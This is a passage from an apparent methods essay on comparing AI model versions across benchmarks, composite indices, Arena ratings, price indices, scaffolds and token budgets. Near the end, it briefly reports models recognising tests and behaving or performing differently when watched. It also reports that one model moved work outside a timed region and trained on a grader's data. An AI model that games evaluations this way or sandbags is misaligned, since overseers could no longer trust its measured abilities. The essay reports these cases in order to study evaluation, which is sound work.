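Chained indices can also drift. Suppose a general version scores 50 on coding and 50 on conversation, and users split their time equally. Its successor, a coding specialist, scores 80 and 40, and users shift to 80% coding. The developer then returns to a general version that scores 50 and 50, and users go back to an equal split. A direct comparison of the first and last versions gives 1. The chained Laspeyres index gives 60/50 for the first step and 50/72 for the second, which multiply to 0.83, so a version with identical scores appears 17% worse. The chained Paasche index gives 1.20, so the same version appears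 20% better. A chained Fisher index gives 1 here, but it can also drift when there are several different versions in between.

### How published composites choose their weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine tests. The November 2026 edition (v5.0.1) of its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category of factual knowledge and hard exam questions. FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model proposes changes to open-source software, counts for 15% of the total, and GDP.pdf, in which a model answers questions about long professional documents, counts for 5%. The equal category weights are a convention for balance and don't estimate how people use the models.

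A test may also gain weight because its questions or answers are private, regardless of how important its task is. When it launched v4.2 in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, so that developers could not tune their models to them. The share rose to 45% in v4.3 and to 60% in v5, the latter according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

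For particular professions, the company does try to match its weights to the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes six industry indices, from law to engineering, based on the job tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Each index gives more weight to skills that occur more often in that industry. Claude Fable 5 led all six, so a buyer choosing only on quality could pick it without settling the weights. The order of the models below it varied by industry.

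When v5 came out, no model led all nine tests. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led three of them, including FrontierCode 2.0, while GPT-6 Astra led two science tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro led a test of work in a computer terminal. When different models lead different tests, changing the weights can change their ranking.

Other composites avoid choosing weights by hand. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the scores, so the fitted model and the choice of benchmarks implicitly determine the weights.

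### One model, several scores

Artificial Analysis changed its category weights three times in 2026. In January (v4.0), the four categories had equal weights. In June (v4.1), agents had 34%, coding and science 24% each, and the general category 18%. In September (v4.2), agents and the general category had 30% each, and coding and science 20% each. The weights became equal again in October (v5.0), but by then the company had replaced or revised every test in the January edition, renamed "agents" as "knowledge work" and moved GDP.pdf into that category.

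These changes move the scores of models that have not changed at all. The July figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* and the September ones from Artificial Analysis:

| Model | July 2026 (v4.1) | September 2026 (v4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

In between, Opus 5's score briefly rose to 63. Artificial Analysis (2026) had upgraded its grading models in August and updated one test, and it attributed the slight rise in scores to more robust grading.

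Replacing one test explains a good part of the later fall. In July, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on jobs in a computer terminal. On its successor, Terminal-Bench 4.0, they scored 49.0% and 39.9%. Since both tests had a weight of 10%, the swap alone would lower Opus 5's index score by about 4.0 points and Sol's by about 4.9. The new test has harder tasks, and Artificial Analysis also runs it with a different scaffold. It separates two models that tied on the old test, which is a good reason to adopt it, but the change means that September totals can't be compared with July totals.

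Readers who ignore the edition numbers will misread progress. The best score dropped from 73 to 50 when v4.0 appeared, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, although no model had become worse. GPT-5.2 held that 50 in January 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led v4.3 in September with 53. Compared directly, these scores would suggest a gain of only three points in eight months. The blogger datamager found that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, and called the decline a "necessary evil" of adding harder tests.

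When the basket of goods in a price index changes, economists compare the old and new baskets using goods priced in both. The three models in the table above allow a rough version of this because they have scores on both editions. Their September scores are 84%, 83% and 80% of their July scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the July edition, so by these ratios it would have scored between 44.6 and 46.8 on the September one. The estimate is a range because the new tests did not affect every model equally, and models built for other purposes could fall outside it.

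The gaps between models' scores change as well. IT之家 reports that the gap between the leading model and the strongest one with open weights (downloadable parameters) grew from 3 points under v4.3 to 12 under v5. New releases may explain some of that. But the same report shows a wider gap even within a single model, with the difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning effort growing from 20 points to 29. Because v5 spreads scores further apart, a wider gap in points need not mean a wider gap in ability.

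Artificial Analysis uses separate indexes to rank current models and to track progress over time. In September it said it had held back updates to keep the Intelligence Index stable through recent model launches, until the pace at the frontier made a change urgent. With v5 it introduced the Progress Index, which uses item response theory, as Epoch AI's index does, to place major language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. The charts over time in its *AI Trends* now use the Progress Index, while the lists of each company's leading model still use the Intelligence Index. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race, dropped the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because v5 re-scored only the newest models and so no longer reached back to 2023.

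Even totals from the same edition can reflect comparisons made on different dates. One of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating from comparisons between models. The company freezes a model's rating on the day the model joins the index and converts it to a score with (Elo − 500) / 2000. An extra 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the total. Freezing keeps old totals from changing, but each total then reflects how the model compared with its opponents on its entry date. Raschka, who reproduces the index scores on his website, notes that the published ratings can change afterwards, so the four category scores may no longer average to the official total.

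### Arena, where users set the mix

On Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, the task weights depend on what visitors happen to type, and nobody sets them. Visitors write their own prompts and vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models:

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

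This is the logistic curve of item response theory with an opponent in place of the item. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of decided votes, and a 400-point lead to winning 91%. Here too only differences matter, so a rating of 1500 means nothing on its own. Ratings can track progress over time only while older, unchanged models remain in the pool and connect new models to old ones, directly or through models in between.

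Ratings can change when the mix of prompts changes, even if the models stay the same. Suppose a newer version wins 40% of votes against an older one on everyday conversation and 80% on coding. If 20% of prompts are about coding, it wins 48% of votes overall and is rated 14 points below the older version. If half the prompts are about coding, it wins 60% and is rated 70 points above. As in the weighting example, the result depends on the weights, but here they come from the visitors and can shift from month to month.

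A change in who votes can have the same effect. Programmers may run the code before they vote, while casual visitors may favour whichever answer reads more smoothly. The mix of opponents matters too, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each system a single strength. If a coding specialist beats one rival more often than that strength predicts and another less often, its rating depends on how often it meets each.

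Arena now runs separate leaderboards for different kinds of use, which makes the mix more visible. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 led the text, code and agent boards in July 2026. OpenAI ranked tenth on the text board, but its GPT-5.5 scored 8.66% above the model average on the agent board. That average changes whenever models join or leave.

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns who gets to compete and how often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants and withdraw any they did not want to publish. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above its true value. A company that publishes only that variant can gain 20 points from luck, which would look like progress on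 a chart.

The study also found that Arena's votes were unevenly distributed. It estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When the researchers trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests that a developer can build a version for Arena's mix of prompts. The researchers also counted 205 models that had quietly stopped appearing in the contests, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Such removals weaken comparisons between old and new versions.

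Arena replied that its rules on testing before release were public, and that it publishes a rating only for the model a developer releases. It disputed the study's simulations and some of its counts, and objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test that does not measure live votes. It also said it would change how it chooses models for contests. The reply addresses part of the selection problem, because a released model keeps collecting votes, which gradually reduce the effect of a lucky early score. It is less convincing on access to data, since a developer that sees more of the prompts can learn more about what voters like.

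### A price index for AI services

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies the economists' methods directly to AI. It builds price indices, covering January 2025 to July 2026, for models that developers sell through programming interfaces. The simplest, a matched-model index, follows each model's own price from month to month and shows prices falling only about 7% a year. It misses most of the improvement in quality, because better quality arrives in new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass.

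Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then asks how prices changed at constant quality. He estimated a single capability θ for each of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. He then fitted this equation to the prices in a window of 13 months:

log p = α + βθ + δ_t + ε

Here p is the listed price of a model in month t, β is the price of an extra unit of capability, and δ_t is that month's price level with capability held constant. He moved the window forward one month at a time and joined the latest change from each window to the series to form a chained index. The index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average listed price rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline came from the rising capability of the models on sale.

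The estimated annual decline in price depends heavily on the distances between models on the capability scale. Zhu's scale uses ten anchor benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for models of different release years, possibly because of contamination. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but under one standard correction for measurement error, it cut the annual decline in log price from 0.75 to 0.35, or from about 53% to 30% in price. The choice of anchors affects this estimate much as the choice of weights affects a composite.

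How to weight tasks in the index remains unresolved. With a single θ, a gain in coding and a gain in conversation count as the same kind of quality, and Zhu leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several. He also lacked spending data covering the whole period, so a listing that nobody buys counts as much as a popular one. He could check the effect of weighting by usage only for a subset of 56 models in 2025, where it increased the annual decline in log price from 1.94 to 3.07.

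His data are thinnest for older models. Testers run frontier models on many benchmarks and neglect other models, so the typical standard error of θ is 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026. Seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so leaks of those seven can't be checked by comparing models from before and after the benchmark was published. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

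The gap is worse for the cost of a completed task, which depends on both a model's price and how much text it generates. Zhu had only one measurement of text generated per model, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. None of the resulting estimates was precise enough to show whether the cost of a task rose or fell.

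## Keeping test conditions comparable: prompts, tools, budgets and retired models

Two versions can take the same test, with the same weight on each task, under different conditions (p and r in Costa's equation). Developers train versions for particular tools and budgets, so a setup that suits one version may limit another's performance.

### Identical conditions or best effort

Testers can run every version under identical conditions, or they can run each version under the best conditions they find for it. Both designs are defensible, but they measure different gaps. With the benchmark, budget and judge fixed, the gap under identical conditions is

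h(θ₂; p, r, j) − h(θ₁; p, r, j)

and the best-effort gap is

maxₚ h(θ₂; p, r, j) − maxₚ h(θ₁; p, r, j)

where maxₚ stands for the highest score over all the prompts and scaffolds that the testers tried. Suppose an older chat model and a newer coding agent take the same programming test in two scaffolds:

| | Plain scaffold | Coding scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 50% | 45% |
| Newer version | 55% | 75% |

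The newer version leads by 5 points if both use the plain scaffold and by 30 if both use the coding scaffold. If each uses the scaffold that suits it, the lead is 75 − 50 = 25 points.

Testing two versions under identical conditions shows the effect of changing the model within that setup, which is what a company needs to know if it plans to swap in a new model and leave the rest of its software alone. The result is weaker evidence of how much more the newer version can do, because the shared setup may hold it back. The newer version may have learned to use tools that the scaffold lacks, or to reason at greater length than the budget allows.

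Best-effort scores support claims about what each version can do. They are more useful for judging whether a model is dangerous, since a model that fails in an unsuitable scaffold may succeed in a better one. But each score is only a lower bound, because a better prompt may exist, so the gap between two scores can overstate or understate the real difference. If testers spend a week tuning the setup for a new version and reuse an old score for its predecessor, they will overstate progress.

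CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US agency NIST, tests models under identical conditions. In its 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran its agent tests in the same simple loop, called ReAct, in which a model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and CAISI capped usage at 1 million weighted tokens on two tests and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of these choices. Its 79% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore comparable with its 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not with a developer's own figure.

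The nonprofit evaluator METR leans towards best effort when it measures time horizons (the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set and check afterwards whether it had enough tokens. The sets are separate because picking the best of several scaffolds on the test itself would favour lucky results, much as private testing of many variants did on Arena.

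### How much the scaffold matters

The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's chart misses much of the recent progress. Many programmers saw a leap in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived alongside a major update to Claude Code, and the essay credits much of the change to such tools. The general objection is reasonable, since developers tune these tools for their own models, but the essay is not quite right that METR tests every model in its own harness, Inspect. Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and METR had tried Claude Code on a few models from April 2025.

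METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the objection. One of its researchers ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and compared the results with those from METR's usual scaffolds, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The researcher then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

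The result is reassuring, but only for those two models on those tasks. METR's tasks run without a human, whereas programmers usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help when there was no user to respond. The researcher also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the model OpenAI built for that scaffold, and doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large difference, equal to about four months of progress on METR's trend since 2023. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 also seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If so, testing both models with the same scaffold would favour one of them.

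Scaffolds can make a large difference on individual tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a task scored by how many times faster the model makes a piece of code. On the standard scaffold, the best speedups were 252× for Opus 4.5, 190× for Opus 4.6 and 399× for Mythos Preview. On an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427×. If we compare only the standard scaffold results, Opus 4.6 looks worse than its predecessor and far behind its successor. If we compare each model's best score, Opus 4.6 comes out ahead of Mythos Preview, but nobody reported a score for Mythos Preview on the experimental scaffold. These are best results, not averages, so luck plays a part.

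The same card reports that Anthropic found a bug that gave every model the same context limit (the amount of text it can take into account at once) of 200,000 tokens, including models that can handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores. The changes did not affect its earlier risk judgments, but anyone who uses Opus 4.6 scores published before the fix may be comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one.

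### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

An early dispute over identical test conditions concerned GPT-4, which many users in 2023 believed was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

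The prompt told the models to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, in replies that averaged 638 characters. The June version's replies averaged 4 characters, enough for a yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The gap between the versions shrank from 33 points to 9, so most of the fall came from the June version not following the instruction.

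In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) responded to an earlier draft of the study. They distinguished capability, which a chatbot acquires mainly in its long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which developers adjust often and cheaply afterwards. The draft had tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. In their view both versions were guessing, so the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability. They also objected to the draft's coding test, which checked whether a reply would run as written and so penalised the June version for adding explanatory text around its code.

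The March version scored 84% on Chen and colleagues' revised test, which included composites. The choice of composites probably explains the high score, which seems to contradict the claim that the model was guessing. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. A model that rejects 16,450 because it ends in 0, but answers "prime" whenever the divisors are hard to find, would do well on the random composites and badly on the difficult ones.

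The reply shows that the study could not establish a loss of capability, but it does not prove that there was none. That would require finding prompts under which the June version matched the March one, and the reply reports none. The result under identical conditions still mattered to developers who had built products on GPT-4, because their prompts could stop working even if the model's underlying ability had not changed, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out.

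More recent models often recognise a test, which is another reason their behaviour can differ from their capability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are. It adds that capable models may also moderate their performance in other evaluations. If the newer of two versions recognises a test and the older one does not, the two are tested under different conditions even when the protocol is the same.

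### The same tasks on different software

In January 2026 METR moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect. It changed its set of tasks at the same time, so it ran a separate check to isolate the effect of the software. Five models attempted the old tasks on both platforms, with these time horizons in minutes and confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
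|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 [4.2–18.1] | 6.0 [2.8–12.4] | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [29–94] | 59 [27–114] | +5% |
| o3 | 94 [49–171] | 78 [39–150] | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 [56–247] | 164 [71–437] | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [104–1285] | 270 [106–1258] | −7% |

All the intervals overlap, but overlap is a weak test here because the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about which tasks happened to be in the suite, and both platforms ran the same tasks. METR therefore compared each model's scores task by task, which removes that uncertainty. On this paired test, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though the estimate for Sonnet 4.5 changed by a third. METR concluded that the two OpenAI models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts, but could not say why Vivaria suited them better.

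The difference between platforms almost disappeared when METR ran three of the models on its new tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon was 6 minutes on Vivaria and 5 on Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. METR attributes only a small share of the changes in its published estimates to the new software. Still, switching platforms can shift one model's estimate by a third in either direction, so a chart that combines Vivaria and Inspect scores could overstate or understate progress.

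### Token budgets and effort settings

Budgets have grown in importance as tests have moved to long tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one shared scaffold. They gave each run far more tokens than usual and recorded when it first reached a correct answer. One set of runs then yields a whole curve, because a run that had not succeeded by a given number of tokens counts as a failure at that budget. The table shows the average gain over the budget that published evaluations typically allow:

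| Benchmark | Typical budget | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the starting budgets were large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes the same line of work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving within the usual small budget.

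The setup also made success easier in other ways. A run counted as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, and in half the runs the model was told whether each submission was right. A user without an answer key would solve fewer problems with the same number of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues found lower solve rates on most benchmarks when they scored only the first or last submission. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. A long run cut short may not match a run with a small budget if the model knows its budget and hurries near the end.

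A fixed token budget distorts comparisons over time because newer models gain more from extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models (Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier time horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. The fitted trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third if the trend is exponential. This is probably because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The gains are uneven, though. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

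AISI nevertheless keeps the lower cap for its main trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the 2.5 million limit and a simple scaffold understate what models can do but keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot estimate a time horizon. The low budget delays this saturation, but the trend describes progress only under that budget.

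Comparing scores from different token budgets is worse than using one low budget throughout. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI found that the average number of steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. NIST later reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, with a limit of 100 million tokens. A chart showing both results would suggest that Kimi K3 had overtaken Opus 4.6, but the difference may come entirely from the tenfold larger budget. In NIST's comparison at 100 million tokens, the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

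McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve. Each point on the curve compares versions under identical conditions, and the upper end better shows what each version can do. However, matching token budgets does not equalize cost. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar capability, depending on the benchmark.

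Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering, but companies don't use a common scale for it. McFadyen and colleagues compared Anthropic's models at "xhigh" with OpenAI's at "high" as the nearest equivalents, whereas CAISI compared Anthropic's at "max" with OpenAI's at "xhigh". Changing the effort makes little difference on a test that is easy for the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 98.3% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at low effort and 99.8% at three higher settings.

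Letting several copies of a model work together can change a score as much as a new release does. On BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent finds obscure information on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team. The older Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. Mythos 5 leads by 3.7 points when both models work alone and by 4.8 when both work as teams, but a team of Opus 4.8 copies scores 0.5 points higher than Mythos 5 alone.

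### Safeguards that change the score

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5, the version for general use, adds classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other topics. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback.

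Benchmark tasks also trigger the classifiers. Anthropic ran each system 445 times on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, the safeguards stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The weights therefore improved on Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, but Fable 5's users got only 1.6 points of that gain.

If Opus 4.8 had done its usual 5.3 points worse on a fifth of the runs, Fable 5 would have lost about 1.1 points, but it lost 3.7. Mythos 5's advantage may be concentrated in the tasks that trigger the classifiers, or changing models in the middle of a job may itself hurt performance. Chance could also explain some of the difference. The two versions scored almost the same on SWE-bench Pro (80.3% and 80%). Anthropic published no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because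 the classifiers block that kind of work.

An analyst should use Mythos 5 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5 to measure what the public can get from it. A trend line that switches between the two partly reflects a policy decision. A safeguarded system's score can also change while its weights stay the same. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic updated the system card to describe a new version of the safeguard against requests to help build competing AI models. The original safeguard altered the model's abilities while it was active, and the new one passes the request to an Opus model. Because the apps use the latest Opus model for these requests, a new Opus release could raise Fable 5's scores.

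### Retired models

The remedy for all these problems is to rerun the older version under the new conditions, but this is often impossible. When METR introduced its new tasks and software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend. To extend the trend back to 2019, METR had to keep the old estimates for its three earliest models. It also measured o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before those models were withdrawn, but still on Vivaria, the older platform. The resulting trend line therefore combines estimates from different tasks and platforms.

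Model retirement also affects grading. DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge. By June 2026 that model was no longer available, so Anthropic graded with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the original paper, changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems. Scores from the new judge therefore cannot be compared directly with the old ones, even for a system whose reports have not changed. If the old reports are saved, a new judge can grade them alongside reports from new systems, without access to the old systems.

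For everything else, testers need a model they can run. If developers preserved the weights of retired models, or kept access open for evaluators, METR could run all 33 models on the same tasks with the same software. Testers could also give an old model today's budgets and scaffolds, to separate progress due to better models from progress due to better tools. The 427× result for Opus 4.6 suggests what testers might find.

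Having a model's weights is not always enough to test it. METR left out GPT-2, whose weights are public, because it would not work with a modern scaffold without substantial changes. A tester also needs the original settings and some check that the model runs as it did before. CAISI could check this for DeepSeek V4 Pro because its weights are open. It ran the model on cloud-based chips with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of graduate-level science questions to rule out errors in its setup.

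## Giving every version the same test

If every version is still available, testers can give all of them the same items under the same protocol and compare the scores. This is the simplest way to measure progress, since any differences in scores should then come only from ability and chance.

The design depends on five conditions. The items and the scoring rule must stay the same across runs. The protocol must be comparable for all versions. No version's training data may include the items or their answers. Scores must be well away from 0% and 100%. Finally, the conclusion can cover only the kind of work the items sample.

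A test can keep its name even when the items or the scaffold change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark of real software issues, labels the test "Flawed". Epoch runs 484 of the test's 500 items and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from January and March of that year are not strictly comparable.

Anthropic handled a similar change better in April 2026, when it gave models more tools on its image tests and replaced the grader on two of those tests. It reran all its earlier models with the new tools and the new grader before comparing them. The old grader, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes failed to return a readable verdict, especially when the tested model had used its tools at length, which would have lowered the scores of the most tool-reliant versions the most.

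### Gains near the ceiling

A rise from 50% to 60% looks twice as large as a rise from 90% to 95%, but other measures reverse the order. The last two rows of the table assume a test of 100 items and treat the two scores as independent:

| | 50% to 60% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 5 |
| Fall in error rate | a fifth (50% to 40%) | a half (10% to 5%) |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 |
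| Standard error of the gap, in points | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The error rate matters most to a customer who has to repair every failed job. On the logistic curve, the same improvement in ability that raises one version's score from 90% to 95% would raise another's from 50% to 68%.

Chance could easily produce either gap on 100 items. The first gap would reach two standard errors at about 200 items, and the second at about 220.

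A tester can learn more from an item-by-item comparison, which uses only the items on which the versions differ. Suppose the newer version solves everything the older one solved and ten more items, raising the score from 50% to 60%. If the versions were equally good, all ten differing items would favour the same version only once in 512 cases. If the score instead rises from 90% to 95% in the same way, only five items differ, and all five would favour the same version once in 16 cases. Even a large improvement is hard to detect near the ceiling because so few unsolved items remain.

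At a score of 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and the test gives only a lower bound on ability. Scores of 0% give only an upper bound, and they are common when the older version was built for other work. A chat model that fails all 100 items of a long coding test may have a true success rate of 3% or of 0.1%. Those rates are 3.4 log-odds units apart, so the test can't show how much its successor has improved.

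### Saturation

Tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, scored between 87.0% and 91.2%.

Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions, reached its limit in April 2026. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of the 35 puzzles that its infrastructure could handle, and the model solved all of them every time. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models. The next version can't score higher than 100%, so Cybench can't measure how much better it is.

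Anthropic had also used a set of AI research tasks to rule out dangerous abilities, because a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up AI research greatly. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human threshold on all of them, so the tasks could no longer rule out those abilities. Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they did not distinguish between recent generations of models.

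Anthropic kept the tasks with no maximum score. On one of them, speeding up the training of a language model, the average speedup rose from 16.5× for Claude Opus 4.5 to 34× for Opus 4.6 and 51.9× for Mythos Preview. Open-ended scores leave more room for cheating, however. In some runs, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those runs, and human reviewers checked all the top scores.

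When a test is nearly full, cost may still separate versions. On BrowseComp, the web-search test, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%, but Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task and Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million. The score shows a small gain and the token count shows a nearly fivefold one. (METR's suite of long tasks was also running short of hard items by early 2026.)

### Contamination and training for the test

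A leaked test item can raise a score without a gain in ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leaks from training aimed at a test, in which a developer gives the model similar problems to practise on or tunes it to the answer format, without using the test items. Either makes the score a poor guide to how well the model does other work of the same kind.

To detect both, testers can write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems without help from any language model. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match with people. When asked to pick the one new problem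 out of five, people succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which people found no harder than the old ones. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the old test's text also tended to drop more, which suggests they had memorised some of it. Phi-2 dropped 6% but still solved more than half the new problems, so it had real skill even though its old score exaggerated it.

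New editions of a yearly competition are a cheaper substitute. *MathArena* (2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a US mathematics contest for school students. To adjust for differences in difficulty, the study compared the models with human contestants at the same percentile in each year. Many models did better on the older edition than that comparison would predict, often by 10% to 20%, which the study attributes to contamination. However, problems that are harder for people may not be harder for models to the same degree. Models released before both contests provide a further check, since they cannot have been trained on either set of problems. Zhang and colleagues made a similar check with GPT-2 and another early model, which scored about the same on both arithmetic tests.

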